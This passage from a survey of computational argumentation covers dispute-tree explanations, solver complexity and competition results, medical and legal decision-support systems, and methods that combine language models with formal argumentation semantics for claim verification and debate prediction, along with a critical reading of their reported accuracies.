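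Fan and Toni produce the second kind by translating the decision into assumption-based argumentation. "Bonds meet every goal" is an assumption, and a rule derives its contrary from "bonds do not provide stability", which is also an assumption. The contrary of that assumption is "bonds provide stability". A similar rule covers low risk. Every goal therefore counts as unmet until there is an argument that the option meets it.

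A *dispute tree* starts with the claim that someone wants to defend. Below each argument for the defence are all the arguments that attack it, and below each attacker is at most one reply. The defence succeeds if it answers every attack and never uses an assumption that it attacks elsewhere. For bonds, the tree contains two attacks:

| Attack on "bonds meet every goal" | Reply |
|---|---|
| They do not provide stability | They bring regular income, which provides stability |
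| They are not low-risk | They have good diversity, which makes the risk low |

Nothing attacks the two replies, so the defence succeeds. Fan and Toni prove that an option meets the criterion exactly when the defence can succeed, so the tree gives the actual grounds for the choice rather than an after-the-fact justification. The lean explanation consists of the goals in the final replies.

The other criteria allow different replies. Suppose someone is choosing between two London hotels, the John Howard and the Ritz. The John Howard is near but not cheap, and the Ritz is neither. The objection that the John Howard is not cheap defeats the claim that it meets every goal. The claim that it is dominant still succeeds, because the defence can reply that the Ritz is not cheap either.

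The tree can also include a dispute about the facts. In another example, a student hall normally costs £50 a night, which is cheap, but this price does not apply during term. The tree starts with the claim that the hall meets every goal. The attack is that the hall is not cheap, the defence is that it costs £50, and the final attack is that it is now term time. A user who knows that term has ended can see which premise to correct. By contrast, the strength changes in an earlier section show how far a number would have to move to reverse a ranking, but they do not identify a mistaken fact.

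Dispute trees can quickly become long. Fan and Toni need a tree with five attacks and five replies to show that one of two places to stay is g-preferred, given only three goals. They support their method with proofs and examples but no user trial, so it remains unclear when people would find a full tree more helpful than a lean explanation.

### Comparison with expected utility

The standard method in decision theory is to rank options by *expected utility*, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. Argumentation can be useful when people cannot supply these utilities and probabilities. Ouerdane and colleagues point out that someone may know that she likes red shoes without knowing whether she prefers them to brown ones. Asking for more precision can also distort the answer. For example, an analyst who asks how much someone would pay for a safer device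 has already assumed that money can compensate for danger.

Argumentation also records the reasons for a choice, which a total does not show. When a fact changes, a user can find the arguments that depend on it. Fan and Toni suggest combining the two approaches by using arguments to calculate utilities that are too complex for a simple formula.

Unlike utilities, pros and cons also show whether an option is good or bad in itself. Utilities have no natural zero, because adding the same number to all of them leaves the ranking unchanged. The best option on a list may therefore still be harmful. Decision theory can deal with this if someone remembers to include "do nothing" among the options.

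Ordinal rules have difficulty with trade-offs that involve probability. In the job example, suppose the high pay is worth 10 and each of the other reasons is worth 2. If the high pay depends on a bonus that arrives with probability p, the expected utility is 10p − 4 for job A and 2 for job B, so A is better if p is above 0.6. Under Lexi, A is better as long as the pay remains a level-3 pro. If doubt about the bonus reduces it to level 2, A has 1 − 2 = −1 at that level and B has 1, so B is better. The user has to decide how much doubt is enough to lower the level, and the ordinal scale provides no basis for that decision. Bonet and Geffner accordingly describe their model as "no substitute for Decision Theory".

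The basic ordinal rules also treat each reason as either present or absent. A price slightly above the budget counts the same as one far above it, unless the user assigns them different levels. *Qualitative Bipolar Decision Rules* outlines an extension to reasons that can hold to different degrees. A non-polar sum can express any exchange rate between reasons, but it needs much the same numbers as expected utility.

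Rules that count reasons are also vulnerable to double counting. Suppose Luc splits his objection to the undemocratic region into "no free press" and "no free elections", and puts both at level 2. The second holiday now has −2 at that level and the first has −1, so Lexi favours the first. Luc has reversed the result without learning anything new about either holiday. BiPoss avoids this problem because it does not count, but it also ignores reasons that really are additional. Expected utility avoids it if the user values each outcome as a whole, but not if the user adds up separate scores for overlapping criteria. Someone who uses Lexi should merge overlapping reasons before counting them.

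Dubois and colleagues assume that the importance of a group of reasons depends only on the importance of each member, but reasons can also affect each other's importance. Suppose two holiday resorts are both rainy and only one has an indoor pool. Discri strikes out the rain because the resorts share it, and treats the pool as a minor advantage, although the rain makes the pool valuable. The user can correct this by moving the pool to a higher level. More general numerical methods can handle such cases directly by giving a value to each combination of reasons, but ten reasons have 1,024 combinations.

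## Computing the results and using them in medicine and law

The graphs in the earlier sections are small enough to evaluate by hand. Larger ones need a program, and its running time depends heavily on which semantics it uses.

### How hard the questions are

A program can find the grounded extension in *polynomial time*, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the graph's size.

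Preferred and stable extensions are harder because a program may have to try many combinations of arguments. Järvisalo, Lehtonen and Niskanen, in *ICCMA 2023*, list the main results:

- Whether an argument belongs to at least one preferred or stable extension is an NP-complete question. A program can quickly check a set that someone offers as proof, but no known method always finds such a set quickly.
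- Whether an argument belongs to every stable extension is coNP-complete. Here the answer "no" has a short proof, namely a stable extension without the argument.
- Whether an argument belongs to every preferred extension is Π₂ᵖ-complete, which is probably harder still. Even a counterexample is hard to check, because one must show that it is not part of any larger admissible set.

The same results hold for assumption-based argumentation (ABA) if no rule has an assumption as its conclusion.

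Argumentation problems are easier on graphs with a simple structure than in the worst case. *Structure-Aware Encodings of Argumentation Properties for Clique-width* (2025) measures simplicity by a number k, which is low if the graph can be built from a few groups of nodes, with all nodes in a group treated alike. For stable semantics, the running time is exponential in k but polynomial in the number of arguments. For preferred semantics, the bound is doubly exponential in k.

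Most solvers translate the question into propositional logic and give it to a satisfiability (SAT) solver, a program that looks for a way to make a formula true. For stable semantics, each argument gets a variable and a formula stating that the argument is accepted exactly when all its attackers are rejected. The two arguments in the Nixon diamond give p ↔ ¬q and q ↔ ¬p, which have two solutions, one for each stable extension. The three witnesses who discredit each other give e ↔ ¬b, c ↔ ¬e and b ↔ ¬c, which have no solution because there is no stable extension.

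To find out whether some stable extension contains p, the program adds the condition that p is true and looks for a solution. To find out whether every stable extension contains p, it adds the condition that p is false. If there is no solution, the answer is yes. Preferred semantics can take many calls to the SAT solver, because the program has to find a complete extension, look for a larger one, and repeat this until there is none.

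### The solver competitions

The International Competition on Computational Models of Argumentation (ICCMA) has compared solvers every two years since 2015. In 2023, the main track used 329 frameworks, which had between 100 and 2.5 million arguments and averaged about 30,000. Solvers had 20 minutes and 16 GB of memory for each question. When an extension could prove the answer, the solver had to supply one, and the organisers checked it with a separate program.

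In February 2026, *ICCMA 2025* (Wallner, 2026) announced the final results of the latest competition. The competition used 322 frameworks, 32 GB of memory and the same time limit (Apostolakis, Popescu and Wallner, *Sixth International Competition on Computational Models of Argumentation*). ICCMA's *Results and Data* gives average penalty scores instead of the share of questions solved, but these scores put an upper limit on the failure rate. Each unsolved question adds a penalty of 2,400 points, so the best solver for the first question below, which averaged 88.2, failed on at most 88.2/2,400 = 3.7% of the frameworks.

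| Does the argument belong to … | Complexity | Solved by the best solver, 2023 | Solved by the best solver, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least one preferred extension? | NP-complete | 95% | over 96% |
| at least one stable extension? | NP-complete | 95% | over 96% |
| every stable extension? | coNP-complete | 92% | over 95% |
| every preferred extension? | Π₂ᵖ-complete | 91% | over 94% |

The two competitions used different samples and memory limits, so the last two columns do not measure progress precisely.

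The type of graph can affect how hard it is to solve more than its size does. In 2023, at least one solver answered each of these four questions for every graph in a family with up to 89,425 arguments. But for some harder semantics, every solver failed on certain artificial graphs with only a few hundred arguments.

The competition also counts an argument as belonging to every stable extension when the framework has none. Solvers found no stable extension in 101 of the 329 frameworks, so most of the 140 "yes" answers to the third question give no reason to accept the argument. Anyone who uses a solver for real decisions should first check that a stable extension exists.

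For ABA, building the arguments can take more computation than evaluating them. The 2023 winner, ASPforABA, works directly with sets of assumptions and solved at least 376 of 400 problems in every task. AcbAr, which first translates the problem into a graph of arguments, solved at most 227 in any task. ASPforABA won every ABA task again in 2025. But size is still a limitation. In 2023, ASPforABA ran out of time or memory in about a quarter of its runs on the largest problems, which had 5,000 statements.

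### Learned approximations

A neural network can learn to predict which arguments an exact solver would accept. Gehlot, Rapberger and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks for Assumption-Based Argumentation*, credit Kuhlmann and Thimm with the first attempt, in 2019. Kuhlmann and Thimm's network processed a test set in under half a second, while an exact solver took over an hour. The network's predictions were correct about 80% of the time.

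A network's accuracy can be misleading because most arguments in the test graphs may be rejected, so a network that rejects nearly everything looks accurate. Cibier and Mailly (2024), in *Graph Convolutional Networks and Graph Attention Networks for Approximating Arguments Acceptability*, tested an earlier network, AFGCNv2, on whether arguments belong to every preferred extension. It was right 91% of the time but recognised only 20% of the arguments that belong to every preferred extension. Accuracy also varies with the test data. The *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2021) describes networks with up to 97% accuracy on data from earlier competitions, while AFGCNv2 achieved between 53% and 91% on the 2023 frameworks.

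Cibier and Mailly's own network, AFGAT, gives more weight to some neighbours of an argument than to others. The table shows its errors on the 2023 frameworks, then results from the 2025 competition for approximate solvers, which allowed one minute per question. FastAFGCN is a more recent network from the AFGCN family.

| Does the argument belong to … | AFGAT: wrong | AFGAT: accepted arguments missed | FastAFGCN: correct in 2025 | Best entry: correct in 2025 |
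|---|---|---|---|---|
| at least one preferred extension? | 12% | 22% | 70% | 94% |
| at least one stable extension? | 13% | 23% | 75% | 96% |
| every preferred extension? | 2% | 20% | 93% | 95% |
| every stable extension? | 27% | 41% | 52% | 95% |

AFGAT's reported error rates may be too low. Cibier and Mailly needed the right answers for comparison, so they left out the frameworks that an exact solver could not finish, which are the ones for which people most need an approximation.

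Methods without learning are often as good or better. HARPER++ computes the grounded extension and, for the third question, answers "yes" only if the argument belongs to it. On the 2023 competition questions, this rule gave 300 correct answers out of 329, and AFGAT gave 297. Another program, FARGO-LIMITED, searches to a fixed depth for an admissible set containing the argument. If it finds one, the argument belongs to some preferred extension, so only its "no" answers can be wrong. This makes it more useful than a network that can be wrong in both its "yes" and "no" answers.

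Gehlot and colleagues trained the first networks for ABA, which reached an F1 score of 0.71 on small frameworks and 0.65 overall. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a method finds most of the accepted assumptions and seldom accepts a wrong one. They then used the predictions to construct whole stable extensions, with an F1 score of 0.85 on small frameworks and about 0.58 on large ones. Errors this frequent might be tolerable in a program that only needs a first guess, but not in one that advises a doctor.

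### Predicting the return of breast cancer

The applications in medicine and law described below rarely need approximations. Longo and Hederman (2013), in *Argumentation Theory for Decision Support in Health-Care*, used just 26 arguments to predict whether breast cancer would return within five years of surgery. They interviewed one expert and turned her knowledge into 16 arguments for or against recurrence and 10 objections to them. For example, young age is a reason to expect no recurrence, and a large tumour is an objection to that reason.

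The strengths come from curves that convert a patient's data into degrees of truth between 0 and 1. In one example, the patient is in her forties and has a fairly large tumour but little spread to the lymph nodes. There are two preferred extensions, one for each prediction. To score an extension, Longo and Hederman multiply the degrees of its arguments for the prediction and then multiply the result by the number of these arguments divided by 26:

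- No recurrence has five arguments, with degrees 0.9, 1, 0.97, 1 and 0.6. The score is 0.52 × 5/26 = 0.10.
- Recurrence has two arguments, with degrees 0.6 and 0.5. The score is 0.30 × 2/26 = 0.02.

The system therefore predicts no recurrence. But with this formula, an extra argument for a prediction can lower its score. If we remove the argument with degree 0.6, the score for no recurrence rises to 0.87 × 4/26 = 0.13. In general, adding an argument to n others raises the score only if its degree is above n/(n + 1).

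Longo and Hederman tested the system on records of 286 patients from Ljubljana, a dataset from 1986, and compared it with six machine-learning methods. They trained each of these in six ways, which gives a range of results:

| Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Argumentation, preferred semantics | 73.4% |
| Decision tables | 73.3–75.5% |
| Alternating decision tree | 65.1–75.2% |
| Best-first decision tree | 62.8–74.1% |
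| Bayesian network | 68.6–73.1% |
| Regression | 66.3–73.1% |
| Multilayer perceptron | 58.1–68.9% |
| Always predicting "no recurrence" | 71.7% |

Three of the other methods did better in at least one set-up, although the paper's abstract, which rounds the first figure to 74%, states that they all performed equally well or worse. A more serious problem is that the arguments gave only five more correct predictions than the rule in the last row, which is not in the paper. That rule ignores the patient's data and is right about the 205 patients whose cancer did not return. Longo and Hederman do not report how many of the 81 recurrences the system predicted, which a doctor looking for high-risk patients would need to know.

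Grounded semantics was far more cautious. It gave a prediction for only eight patients and was right about seven of them.

The system needs no training data, it could handle the nine incomplete records without filling in the gaps, and a doctor can read the arguments behind each prediction. No doctors used it in the study, so there is no evidence that it improved their decisions. Longo and Hederman also mention earlier work on comparing treatments from clinical evidence and on helping groups of oncologists discuss larynx cancer, but they give no measurements of how that work affected patients or decisions.

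### Rules with priorities in clinics and administration

Gorgias, a system from 1994, lets experts state priorities directly instead of calculating scores. They write rules for each option, and further rules that determine which of these takes priority in which circumstances. A priority is itself an argument, so a higher priority can overrule it.

*Application Level Explanations for Argumentation-based Decision Making*, by Spanoudakis, Kakas and Koumi, illustrates this with an assistant that sorts social media posts. The user wants to see posts from her manager and hide posts about politics. When her manager posts about politics, both rules apply, and she prefers to hide the post if it is negative. In that case, the assistant recommends hiding the post and explains that the reason to hide it is stronger than the reason to show it. If the assistant has only assumed that the post is negative,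 it asks her to confirm this.

Medica uses the same method to decide who may see a patient's medical records under the law of an EU country. It distinguishes six levels of access and eight kinds of applicant, such as the patient, a relative or the family doctor. Access also depends on the purpose of the request and the patient's consent. The legislation supplies both the rules and their priorities, so nobody has to estimate strengths. When a doctor asks for a blood test result to treat a patient, the hospital clerk sees the permitted level of access and the article of the law that justifies it. If the applicant wants more access, Medica can list the further conditions that would allow it.

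GAID, a diagnostic assistant for gynaecology, is much larger, covering 137 diseases and over a thousand symptoms, test results and other factors. Its developers gathered the medical knowledge using SoDA, a structured method, and expressed the relative strength of the reasons as priorities that depend on the patient's situation. The doctor enters the patient's data, receives a list of suspected diseases, and can ask why each one is on it. An explanation may also include something to check, such as whether the patient has had the HPV vaccine.

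Spanoudakis and colleagues do not report the accuracy of either system or compare them with another method. They cite a 2022 pilot study of GAID but give no figures from it. Medica would be fairly easy to test, since lawyers could independently decide a sample of requests for comparison. GAID is intended to avoid overdiagnosing common diseases without missing emergencies, and a trial could count both kinds of error with and without the system.

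### Finding the most similar court case

Research on legal argument is extensive, and a survey of computational models of it in the Journal of Applied Logics (2025) runs to about a hundred pages. *An Explainable Multi-Attribute Decision Model based on Argumentation* (Zhong, Fan and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that lawyers have tried. It extends Fan and Toni's method for choosing by goals. The options are past cases, and the goals are to match the features of a new case. Among the past cases that match best, the system prefers the one with the fewest irrelevant features. It gives every feature equal weight. A program generates the arguments from a table of features, but someone must first extract these features from the court records.

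In the first of three tasks, an adult stole goods of extremely high value, which were later found. There were three past cases to compare:

- a defendant under 18 who had stolen repeatedly with others, which matches none of the three features
- an adult who stole two trailers of extremely high value that were not found, which matches two
- an adult who stole less valuable goods with others, also not found, which matches one.

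The second case is therefore the most similar.

Zhong and colleagues gave the tasks to 33 lawyers and judges in the Chinese cities of Guangzhou and Foshan. In the three tasks, 97%, 84% and 97% of those who chose a case chose the same one as the system. The participants saw the system's recommendation and had only three cases to choose from, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. A fair test would ask them to choose before showing them the recommendation.

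The participants also rated the explanations from 1 to 5. Explanations in ordinary language averaged 3.85 and dispute trees 3.40, a difference that was barely statistically significant. The participants had no training in reading the trees, so the result applies to first-time users.

Zhong and colleagues do not test whether the recommended cases predict real sentences, but their materials allow a small check. The new case in each of the first two tasks reappears, with its sentence, among the past cases of the next task. In the first task, the most similar past case and the new case both led to ten years in prison and a fine of 10,000 yuan. In the second, both led to three years and three months in prison and a fine of 3,000 yuan. However, the value of the stolen goods alone would have given the same two predictions. To show that the arguments improve the predictions, a larger test would need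 cases in which other features change the sentence.

### The cost of the knowledge base

Someone has to write the rules, and the number of priorities can grow quickly. The policy for sorting social media posts takes five sentences in English, but three basic rules and sixteen priority rules in Gorgias. The English sentences also contradict each other, since one makes all posts from the manager important and a later one hides some of them. The programmer has to notice this and decide which sentence takes precedence.

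The effort of writing the rules depends on how much of it others have already done. Medica's developers could start from a law that lists the relevant roles and purposes. GAID's developers had no such text, and its 137 diseases and over a thousand factors give more than 137,000 possible combinations of a disease and a factor. Most are presumably irrelevant, but an expert has to identify the relevant ones. The rules also need maintenance. Longo and Hederman note that recent discoveries would allow new arguments about breast cancer, but they could use only the factors recorded in the old dataset. Extracting arguments from text automatically could reduce the work, though experts would still have to check the results.

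None of these studies shows that users made better decisions. Comparing a system's users with unaided users would not be enough to show that the arguments help, because doctors who did better with GAID might have benefited from its list of diseases rather than its explanations. A controlled trial therefore needs three groups that decide the same cases: one without the system, one with only its recommendations, and one with its recommendations and arguments. Some of the recommendations should be wrong. If the arguments are useful, the third group should reject more of the wrong recommendations than the second, without rejecting more of the correct ones.

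## Using argumentation frameworks with language models

Building GAID required gathering medical knowledge about 137 diseases. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write arguments on almost any subject in seconds. It can also answer a question directly, but the reasons it gives may not be the ones that produced its answer, and a user who disputes a reason cannot be sure how the answer will change. In several systems, therefore, a language model supplies the arguments, the attacks and supports, and often the initial strengths, and a formal semantics calculates the result.

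### Four stages

Han, Xiong and Ma (2026), in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, describe these systems in four stages:

1. *Construction*: the system forms the arguments and decides which ones attack or support which.
2. *Assessment*: it gives them initial strengths or preferences.
3. *Formal reasoning*: a semantics calculates final strengths or an extension.
4. *Decision*: a fixed rule turns this result into a verdict, or a language model gives the verdict after seeing the result.

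| System | Arguments | Assessment | Semantics | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArgLLM | pros and cons written by a model | model's scores | DF-QuAD | threshold of 0.5 |
| ArgRAG | retrieved passages | 0.5 for all | quadratic energy | threshold of 0.5 |
| ArgCheck | collected evidence | priorities between sources | grounded | language model |
| LLM-ASPIC+ | arguments built from rules | preferences between rules | grounded | language model |
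| Qnt-Arg | reasons written from each speaker's viewpoint | models' scores | DF-QuAD with weighted relations | threshold of 0.5 |
| Qlt-Arg | retrieved passages | credibility scores | grounded | language model |

The last column matters for explanations. With a threshold, the graph and its numbers fully determine the verdict. In ArgCheck, LLM-ASPIC+ and Qlt-Arg, the final model receives the grounded extension as guidance, but its verdict need not follow from it.

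### ArgLLM

*Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) introduced ArgLLM, which decides whether a claim is true. ArgLLM prompts a language model for one short argument supporting the claim and one attacking it. At depth 2, it also prompts for one argument supporting and one attacking each of these, which gives seven arguments including the claim. It then uses a second prompt to get the model's confidence, from 0% to 100%, that each argument is valid and relevant. Finally, DF-QuAD calculates the claim's strength.

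The claim can start at a neutral score of 0.5 or at the model's confidence in it. With a neutral start and depth 1, DF-QuAD labels the claim true exactly when the supporter scores higher than the attacker, so the formal step only compares the two scores.

In one example, the claim is that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain. The supporting argument has strength 0.85, the attacking argument has strength 0.70, and the claim's final strength is 0.75. Solving w + (1 − w) × 0.15 = 0.75 gives an initial strength of about 0.71. The two arguments therefore raised the claim's strength by only 0.04, and most of the final strength came from the model's unexplained initial confidence in the claim.

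Freedman and colleagues tested seven models on three sets of 500 claims, half of them true. The claims concerned common misconceptions, questions that need several steps of reasoning, and medical examinations. Averaging the accuracies in their table gives:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Direct question | 66.4% |
| Model's confidence in the claim | 65.7% |
| Chain of thought (the model reasons in steps first) | 68.1% |
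| ArgLLM, neutral start, depth 1 | 60.4% |
| ArgLLM, neutral start, depth 2 | 61.6% |
| ArgLLM, model's confidence as the start, depth 1 | 66.0% |
| ArgLLM, model's confidence as the start, depth 2 | 65.4% |

The best version of ArgLLM is only 0.3 points more accurate than the confidence score it starts from. On the medical claims, the larger model GPT-4o was 85% accurate when asked directly, 83% with the best version of ArgLLM, and 74% with ArgLLM given a neutral start at depth 1. Freedman and colleagues argue that comparable accuracy is enough because ArgLLM also provides an explanation. But its accuracy depends largely on the initial confidence score, which the arguments do not explain.

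Later systems obtain the arguments or their strengths differently. *MArgE* (2025) combines arguments from several language models. In *ART* (2026), an argument's strength depends on a tournament in which a judge model makes pairwise comparisons of the arguments that support and attack it.

### ArgRAG

In *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), a search program finds documents and a language model answers from them. The documents may be irrelevant or contradict each other. ArgRAG, from Zhu, Potyka and colleagues (2025), in *ArgRAG*, handles them as follows:

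1. It retrieves five or ten passages and gives each passage and the claim an initial strength of 0.5.
2. A language model labels each passage as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant, and the system drops the irrelevant ones.
3. The model also identifies passages that support or contradict each other. The system adds these relations in both directions.
4. Quadratic energy calculates the final strengths, in small steps because the graph may have cycles. The claim counts as true if it ends at 0.5 or above.

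If no relevant passage remains, the language model answers without evidence.

Zhu and colleagues tested three GPT models on PubHealth, a set of public health claims, and RAGuard, a set of political claims with misleading evidence from the discussion site Reddit. With GPT-4.1-mini and ten passages, the results were:

| Method | PubHealth | RAGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Language model without retrieval | 83.8% | 72.5% |
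| Ordinary RAG | 67.0% | 71.6% |
| ArgRAG | 89.8% | 80.4% |

Much of this gain may not depend on a formal semantics. Without the relations between passages, every passage keeps its strength of 0.5. The claim's final strength is then at least 0.5 exactly when it has at least as many supporters as attackers, which is a majority vote with ties counted as true. Zhu and colleagues found that this simplified version already did better than the model without retrieval. Adding the relations between passages improved accuracy further, particularly on RAGuard. Replacing quadratic energy with DF-QuAD or the Euler-based semantics made little difference, as one would expect if the numbers of supporting and attacking passages usually determine the verdict.

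### Grounded extensions as advice

ArgCheck and LLM-ASPIC+ either accept an argument or don't, instead of scoring it. According to Han and colleagues, ArgCheck collects evidence, ranks sources by priority, and gives the grounded extension to a language model that makes the final judgement. LLM-ASPIC+ extracts preferences between rules and also uses the grounded extension to guide a final model. Han and colleagues include neither system in their comparison, but their own Qlt-Arg has the same last two stages as ArgCheck.

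In *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (2026), the formal part has more control. A language model translates a problem into a logic program, and a solver computes the answer. If the solver reports an error, the model revises the program. This method performed 52% better on average than the language models alone, with a large advantage on problems with defaults and exceptions. Such problems suit a solver because their answers, unlike the winner of a public debate, follow from stated rules.

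### The comparison on debates

Han and colleagues designed Qnt-Arg for debates. It works in five steps:

1. For each selected speaker, a language model reads the transcript and writes one argument for or against the claim from that speaker's viewpoint.
2. At depth 2, it writes two more arguments per speaker, one supporting a first-level argument and one attacking a first-level argument.
3. It scores the validity of each argument, and separately the validity of its relation to its target.
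4. A *decision model*, which returns probabilities for fixed answers instead of text, reads the original debate and supplies the claim's initial strength. Han and colleagues call this the *prior*.
5. DF-QuAD calculates the result, with each argument's strength multiplied by the score of its relation.

They tested it on 2,186 true-or-false questions from six datasets, after removing explicit statements of the outcome:

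- CMV: did a chain of replies on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView change the original poster's mind?
- DebateArt: did the side in favour win an online debate?
- CEDAR: did the affirmative side win a debate in Chinese?
- IQ2: did the side for the motion gain more audience support?
- Supreme Court: did the petitioner win?
- AfD: did a Wikipedia deletion discussion end in the stated outcome?

The language model was DeepSeek-V4-Flash, without its thinking mode, and the decision model was Perplexity Decider. "Majority vote" below means the most common of five answers from the language model.

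| Method | CMV | DebateArt | CEDAR | IQ2 | Supreme Court | AfD | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 68.5 | 70.2 | 58.3 | 59.0 | 77.0 | 97.4 | 74.38 |
| Chain of thought | 69.3 | 70.2 | 58.1 | 59.0 | 81.6 | 97.6 | 75.62 |
| Majority vote | 69.1 | 74.5 | 60.1 | 56.2 | 83.6 | 97.2 | 76.44 |
| Decision model | 70.3 | 77.7 | 66.5 | 60.0 | 76.6 | 97.8 | 76.99 |
| ArgLLM, depth 1 | 62.0 | 61.7 | 51.7 | 53.3 | 64.6 | 87.4 | 65.69 |
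| ArgLLM, depth 2 | 61.2 | 63.8 | 51.7 | 48.6 | 65.2 | 83.6 | 64.64 |
| Qnt-Arg, depth 1 | 72.3 | 77.7 | 66.9 | 59.0 | 80.2 | 97.8 | 78.32 |
| Qnt-Arg, depth 2 | 70.9 | 76.6 | 67.9 | 60.0 | 81.0 | 97.8 | 78.41 |

Qnt-Arg at depth 2 has the best overall accuracy, 1.42 percentage points above the decision model alone, or a net gain of 31 correct answers. Judging by the percentages, 22 of the 31 come from the 500 Supreme Court questions, on which a simple majority vote was more accurate than Qnt-Arg. On DebateArt, IQ2 and AfD, the arguments did not improve on the decision model. The models may also have learned the results of some published court cases in training. Removing the outcome from the transcript would not prevent this.

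The comparison puts ArgLLM at a disadvantage because Han and colleagues ran it with a neutral start. Freedman and colleagues had already found that version several points less accurate than the one that uses the model's confidence.

### The prior and the formal step

An *ablation*, a test that removes or replaces one component at a time, shows which components the accuracy depends on. All argument-based rows below use depth 2.

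| Configuration | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ArgLLM: neutral start, one score per argument | 64.64% |
| Speakers' arguments, neutral start, one score per argument | 72.37% |
| Speakers' arguments, neutral start, separate relation scores | 74.75% |
| Speakers' arguments, decision model's prior, one score per argument | 76.72% |
| Full Qnt-Arg | 78.41% |
| Decision model alone | 76.99% |

The largest gain, 7.73 points, came with the change from ArgLLM's general pros and cons to arguments based on what the speakers said. Adding the prior to a system that already has separate relation scores gains another 3.66 points. Without the prior, Qnt-Arg is only 0.37 points better than asking the language model directly. The versions with one score per argument rate the argument and its relation to its target together. With the prior, the single-score version is slightly worse than the decision model alone,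 so in this test the arguments improved on the prior only when the system scored the argument and its relation separately.

Accuracy also depends on the source of the prior. It is 75.30% when the language model supplies the prior and 76.53% when the decision model supplies every score, including those for the arguments.

To test the formal step itself, Han and colleagues gave a language model the same arguments, scores, relations and prior as DF-QuAD and asked it for the verdict. The language model was right 75.07% of the time, and DF-QuAD was right 78.41% of the time. This is the best evidence for the formula, since both methods had the same information. However, the language model also did worse than the prior alone, which was right 76.99% of the time. DF-QuAD may have done better mainly because it moves away from a good prior only when the arguments strongly favor one side.

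The arguments helped most when the decision model was unsure. When the model gave one answer a probability of at least 0.8, Qnt-Arg corrected 25 errors and introduced 33. On the remaining questions, Qnt-Arg corrected 39 more errors than it introduced. Ignoring the arguments when the model was confident would have raised overall accuracy to about 78.8%, but this cut-off was chosen after seeing the results and needs to be tested on new debates.

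One correction concerned a debate about performance-enhancing drugs in sport, in which the side in favour gained 19 points of audience support and won. The decision model gave a probability of only 0.385 to the claim that this side would win. Two of the generated rebuttals questioned whether emotional anecdotes would convert undecided voters. These two rebuttals raised the claim's final value from 0.492 to 0.526, just enough for the correct verdict.

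### Fact verification with conflicting evidence

Qlt-Arg treats each retrieved passage as an argument. A language model finds the contradictions between passages, and a decision model scores each passage's credibility. The more credible of two contradictory passages attacks the other. The final language model then receives all the passages, their credibility scores and a list of the passages in the grounded extension.

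For example, one question is whether a very spicy pepper burned a hole through a man's oesophagus. A report's headline describes a burn, but its body attributes the injury to vomiting. The decision model gives the headline 0.40 and the body 0.62, so the body attacks the headline, which is excluded from the grounded extension. The language model answers yes when given only the passages, but correctly answers no when also given this information.

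Attacks always run from more credible passages to less credible ones, so the graph has no cycles, and preferred and stable semantics would give the same result as grounded semantics. Ties are a weakness, because two contradictory passages with equal credibility do not attack each other, so the grounded extension can contain both.

Han and colleagues tested Qlt-Arg on three fact-checking datasets, CONFACT, AVeriTeC and DeepFact-Bench. Each cell gives the accuracy with five passages, then with ten. The decision model here was Jev.

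| Method | CONFACT | AVeriTeC | DeepFact-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, no retrieval | 78.6 | 68.0 | 84.0 |
| Language model with passages | 76.9 / 78.2 | 76.5 / 78.0 | 84.4 / 83.0 |
| Decision model, no retrieval | 65.3 | 72.0 | 83.0 |
| Decision model with passages | 75.9 / 76.3 | 79.5 / 80.0 | 86.5 / 86.0 |
| ArgRAG | 68.7 / 68.7 | 63.5 / 62.3 | 81.0 / 79.5 |
| Qnt-Arg | 70.4 / 69.5 | 75.0 / 76.4 | 86.0 / 84.0 |
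| Qlt-Arg on every question | 79.1 / 80.3 | 75.9 / 77.9 | 81.0 / 82.0 |
| Qlt-Arg with filtering | 77.1 / 78.4 | 78.0 / 80.5 | 87.5 / 84.0 |

ArgRAG did worse than ordinary retrieval in all six cases, the reverse of its original results. The datasets differ, but the newer language model also seems better at using retrieved passages. These passages raised its accuracy on AVeriTeC by 8.5 to 10 points, whereas ordinary retrieval made the older models less accurate in Zhu and colleagues' tests.

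The last row uses Qlt-Arg only if the grounded extension excludes at least one passage. Otherwise the language model answers from the passages alone. With ten passages, the grounded extension contained every passage, and so did not distinguish between them, for 73% of CONFACT questions, 82% of AVeriTeC questions and 94% of DeepFact-Bench questions.

Filtering helped on AVeriTeC and DeepFact-Bench but reduced accuracy on CONFACT by almost two points. The CONFACT percentages are consistent with a set of 611 questions. When applied to all of them with five passages, Qlt-Arg answered 13 more correctly than the language model given the same passages. With filtering, it answered only one more correctly. Twelve of the 13 therefore came from questions on which the grounded extension excluded nothing, so selecting passages by formal semantics cannot explain that gain. The credibility scores or the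 wording of the longer prompt may have helped.

Another ablation on CONFACT, with ten passages, supports the same conclusion. The language model's accuracy was 80.33% with both the credibility scores and the list of accepted passages, 78.52% with the scores alone and 78.23% with neither. Providing only the list reduced accuracy to 76.72%.

On the other two datasets, the best results with filtering are 0.5 and 1 point higher than the decision model's results with the same passages. The decision model does better in two of the four settings on those datasets. Han and colleagues introduced the filter after analysing these datasets, so its gains need confirmation on new questions.

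### Mining arguments from debates

ArgLLM generates its own arguments, but many users want to analyse arguments people have already made. *Argument mining* automatically extracts arguments and their relations from text. *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (Alfano, Greco and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to turn a debate into a scored graph that also records speakers, parties and topics. A user can then ask, for instance, for the strongest left-wing arguments on climate policy and get an answer with numerical scores.

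A specialised model marks the arguments in the text, with an F1 score of 0.92. For each pair of arguments, a language model then gives the probabilities that the later one attacks the earlier one, supports it or is unrelated to it. If the chosen type of relation has probability p, its strength is p minus the combined probability of the other two types, which equals 2p − 1. A probability of 0.75 therefore gives a strength of 0.5, and a relation with a probability below 0.5 is left out of the graph.

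To set the initial strength of an argument, they first ask a language model for a score. They then adjust it by how predictable the argument's words were, given the preceding text:

initial strength = prompted score × (1 + predictability − average predictability).

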